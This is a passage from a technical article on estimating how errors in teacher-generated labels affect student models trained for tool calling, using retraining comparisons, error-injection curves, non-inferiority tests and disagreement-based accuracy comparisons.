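*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a programming benchmark, argues that errors in an answer key matter less when a developer is comparing two models, because they affect both models and mostly cancel out. Corrupting up to about 15% of the labels changed few rankings. The argument works when an error lowers every model's score by about the same amount, which evidently wasn't so for GPT-5 on the airline tasks. It fails completely when the generator wrote the test and the developer is comparing a student trained on raw records with one trained on corrected records. The first student has learned the mistakes in the answer key and the second hasn't, so the test favours the worse student.

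### Training on raw and corrected records

The most direct way to measure the harm is to correct the labels and train again. Both training runs should use the same settings and the same requests in the same order, so that they differ only in the labels that reviewers changed. Deleting the bad records instead would also change the number of records and the requests they cover. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of damaged and undamaged data came close to this design, though the two datasets differed in more than their labels.

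In *CHSM8*, the first version of the student contradicted the reference data in 4.5% of its labels, and a version trained after a repair step did so in 0.5%. Most of the first version's errors therefore seem to have come from the teacher rather than from the student's small size. A tool-calling developer can run the same kind of experiment on part of a file. At two minutes per record, reviewing 3,000 records takes 100 hours, while reviewing 50,000 would take almost 1,700.

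One student of each kind isn't enough, because training involves chance. In Schröder's retraining example, with 87 answers gained and 57 lost out of 2,340, the net gain of 1.3 points has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{87+57}}{2340} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

That difference between two students trained on the same file is significant by the usual test (p ≈ 0.01). But the standard error accounts only for the choice of questions, not for random variation between training runs. A developer should therefore train several pairs of students, with a new seed for each pair, and base the standard error on how much the difference varies from pair to pair.

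Agents' test scores also vary between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one model 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use test graded by a judge model, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Each student model needs many runs on such a test.

### Adding errors at known rates

A developer can also add errors on purpose and plot the student's score against the error rate, which gives a sensitivity curve. For example, the developer could start with reviewed records, replace 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with wrong ones, and train three students at each rate. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the slope of a straight line fitted to the 12 scores has a standard error of about 0.04 points per percentage point of error rate.

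If the slope is 0.25, roughly what Yuan and colleagues' results suggest, a 1% error rate lowers the score by 0.25 points, with a margin of error of about 0.09. Using the same 12 runs to compare six students at 0% with six at 1% would give a margin of 1.3 points, far too wide to detect that drop.

The extra precision depends on the line being straight, and it won't be straight for repeated errors. If a tool has 600 records in a file of 50,000, an ideal greedy student switches to the wrong call when 300 of them, or 0.6% of the file, contain the same error. The developer therefore needs a second curve, made by adding the same mistake to a growing share of one tool's labels and scoring that tool separately. Mistakes found in an audit are better to add than random errors.

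Separating calls that change data from lookups is also useful. In the original τ-bench runs that Cuadron and colleagues analysed, each extra or missing call that changed data was associated with 55% to 96% lower odds of success, depending on the model and domain. For lookups, the drop was at most 19%. Calls that change data made up only 14% to 18% of the steps, so a curve based on randomly chosen calls would mostly measure errors in lookups.

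### Tracing failures to nearby records

Developers can avoid the expense of training another student by testing one that already exists. For each test request, the developer finds the most similar training records and has a person check their labels. The developer then compares the student's error rate on requests whose similar records are labeled correctly with its error rate on requests whose similar records are mislabeled.

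The difficulty is that the generator makes more mistakes on hard requests, and so would a student trained on perfect labels. Adding a student trained on corrected records helps to separate the two causes, as these invented figures show:

| Student's error rate | Nearest labels right | Nearest labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw records | 8% | 30% |
| Trained on corrected records | 7% | 12% |

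The raw student does 22 points worse on those requests, but the corrected student also does 5 points worse, so the better estimate of the wrong labels' effect is 17 points. Without a corrected student, the developer can check whether the student's wrong calls match the wrong labels nearby. If the records treat feet as metres and the student does too, the records are fairly clearly the source of the error, unless the student already made it before training.

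### Showing that the harm is small

Finding no significant difference between the raw and corrected students doesn't prove that the errors were harmless, because the test may have been too small to detect the harm. In Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, GPT-5 scored 58.0% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, with a standard error of 7.1 points. If a developer tested two students separately with that precision, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 10 points. If one student were truly 15 points worse, the difference would be significant only about a third of the time.

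The developer should ask how much harm the errors could have done. Before testing, the developer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss in performance, and then checks that the upper 95% confidence limit on the loss is below it. Drug trials use this method, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. An equivalence test also checks that the new treatment isn't much better.

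For *k* pairs of students with a mean loss of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of *s* between pairs, the upper limit is

$$\bar d + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here *t* accounts for the small number of pairs. It is 2.92 for three pairs and 1.83 for ten. The table uses a margin of 1 point.

| Pairs | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Significant loss? | Upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
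| 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | No | 2.0 | Undecided |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | No | 0.9 | Loss within the margin |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.8 | Real loss, but within the margin |

The margin, like the tolerable error rate for labels, should be based on the cost of mistakes, not on the precision of the test. It equals the acceptable extra monthly cost divided by what a month of calls would cost if every call were wrong. With the earlier budget and costs, the margin is 5 percentage points for the timetable lookup and 0.05 percentage points for ticket booking.

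The second margin is out of reach for almost any test. Suppose the two students are equally accurate, but one is right and the other wrong on 6% of requests, as in Schröder's example. To have an 80% chance of confirming a margin of δ, the developer needs about

$$\frac{6.2 \times 0.06}{\delta^2}$$

requests. That is 150 for the timetable and 1.5 million for bookings, even before allowing for differences between training runs. For bookings, a test score can't replace label review and confirmation by the user.

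Each important tool also needs its own margin and enough test requests to check it, because a complete failure on a tool that receives 1% of requests lowers the overall score by only 1 point.

### Can the student surpass its generator?

One argument for leaving records uncorrected is that the generator's error rate isn't a limit, because a student can become more accurate than its generator on a narrow task. Outvoting removes scattered errors, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments a student with further practice slightly outscored its teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), which trains small models to classify particle jets, reports that students inherited some of their teachers' mistakes but that learning from a teacher removed many more mistakes than it added. In some cases, though, a student trained without a teacher was already better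 than the teacher, and adding the teacher made it more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

Students don't always surpass their teachers. In *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026), no student was more accurate on whole answers than its training labels. In *CHSM8*, the student clearly surpassed its teacher only after the repair.

A test labelled by the generator cannot show that the student is better than the generator, which would score 100% by definition. The labels have to come from people who haven't seen the generator's answers, from real outcomes, or from a program that sets the right answer in advance. *τ²-Bench* (2025) uses a program to build its telecom tasks and checks them automatically, which it describes as "ensuring correctness by design", though Sierra's later corrections included telecom.

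The comparison needs fewer independent labels than it may seem, because only disagreements affect it. If the student is right and the generator wrong on *F* requests, and the reverse is true on *L*, the student's accuracy minus the generator's is

$$\frac{F-L}{n}$$

Suppose the student and the generator disagree on 100 of 2,000 requests. Reviewers who don't know which model made which call find the student right on 60, the generator right on 30 and both wrong on 10. The student is then 1.5 percentage points more accurate, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p ≈ 0.002).

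This doesn't show how accurate either model is, because any errors they share are counted among the 1,900 agreements. The developer also has to review a random sample of the agreements. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) names a set of about 50 human-labelled items as its most valuable next step, but if the models shared an error on 3% of the agreements, a random sample of 50 would include none of those errors 22% of the time.
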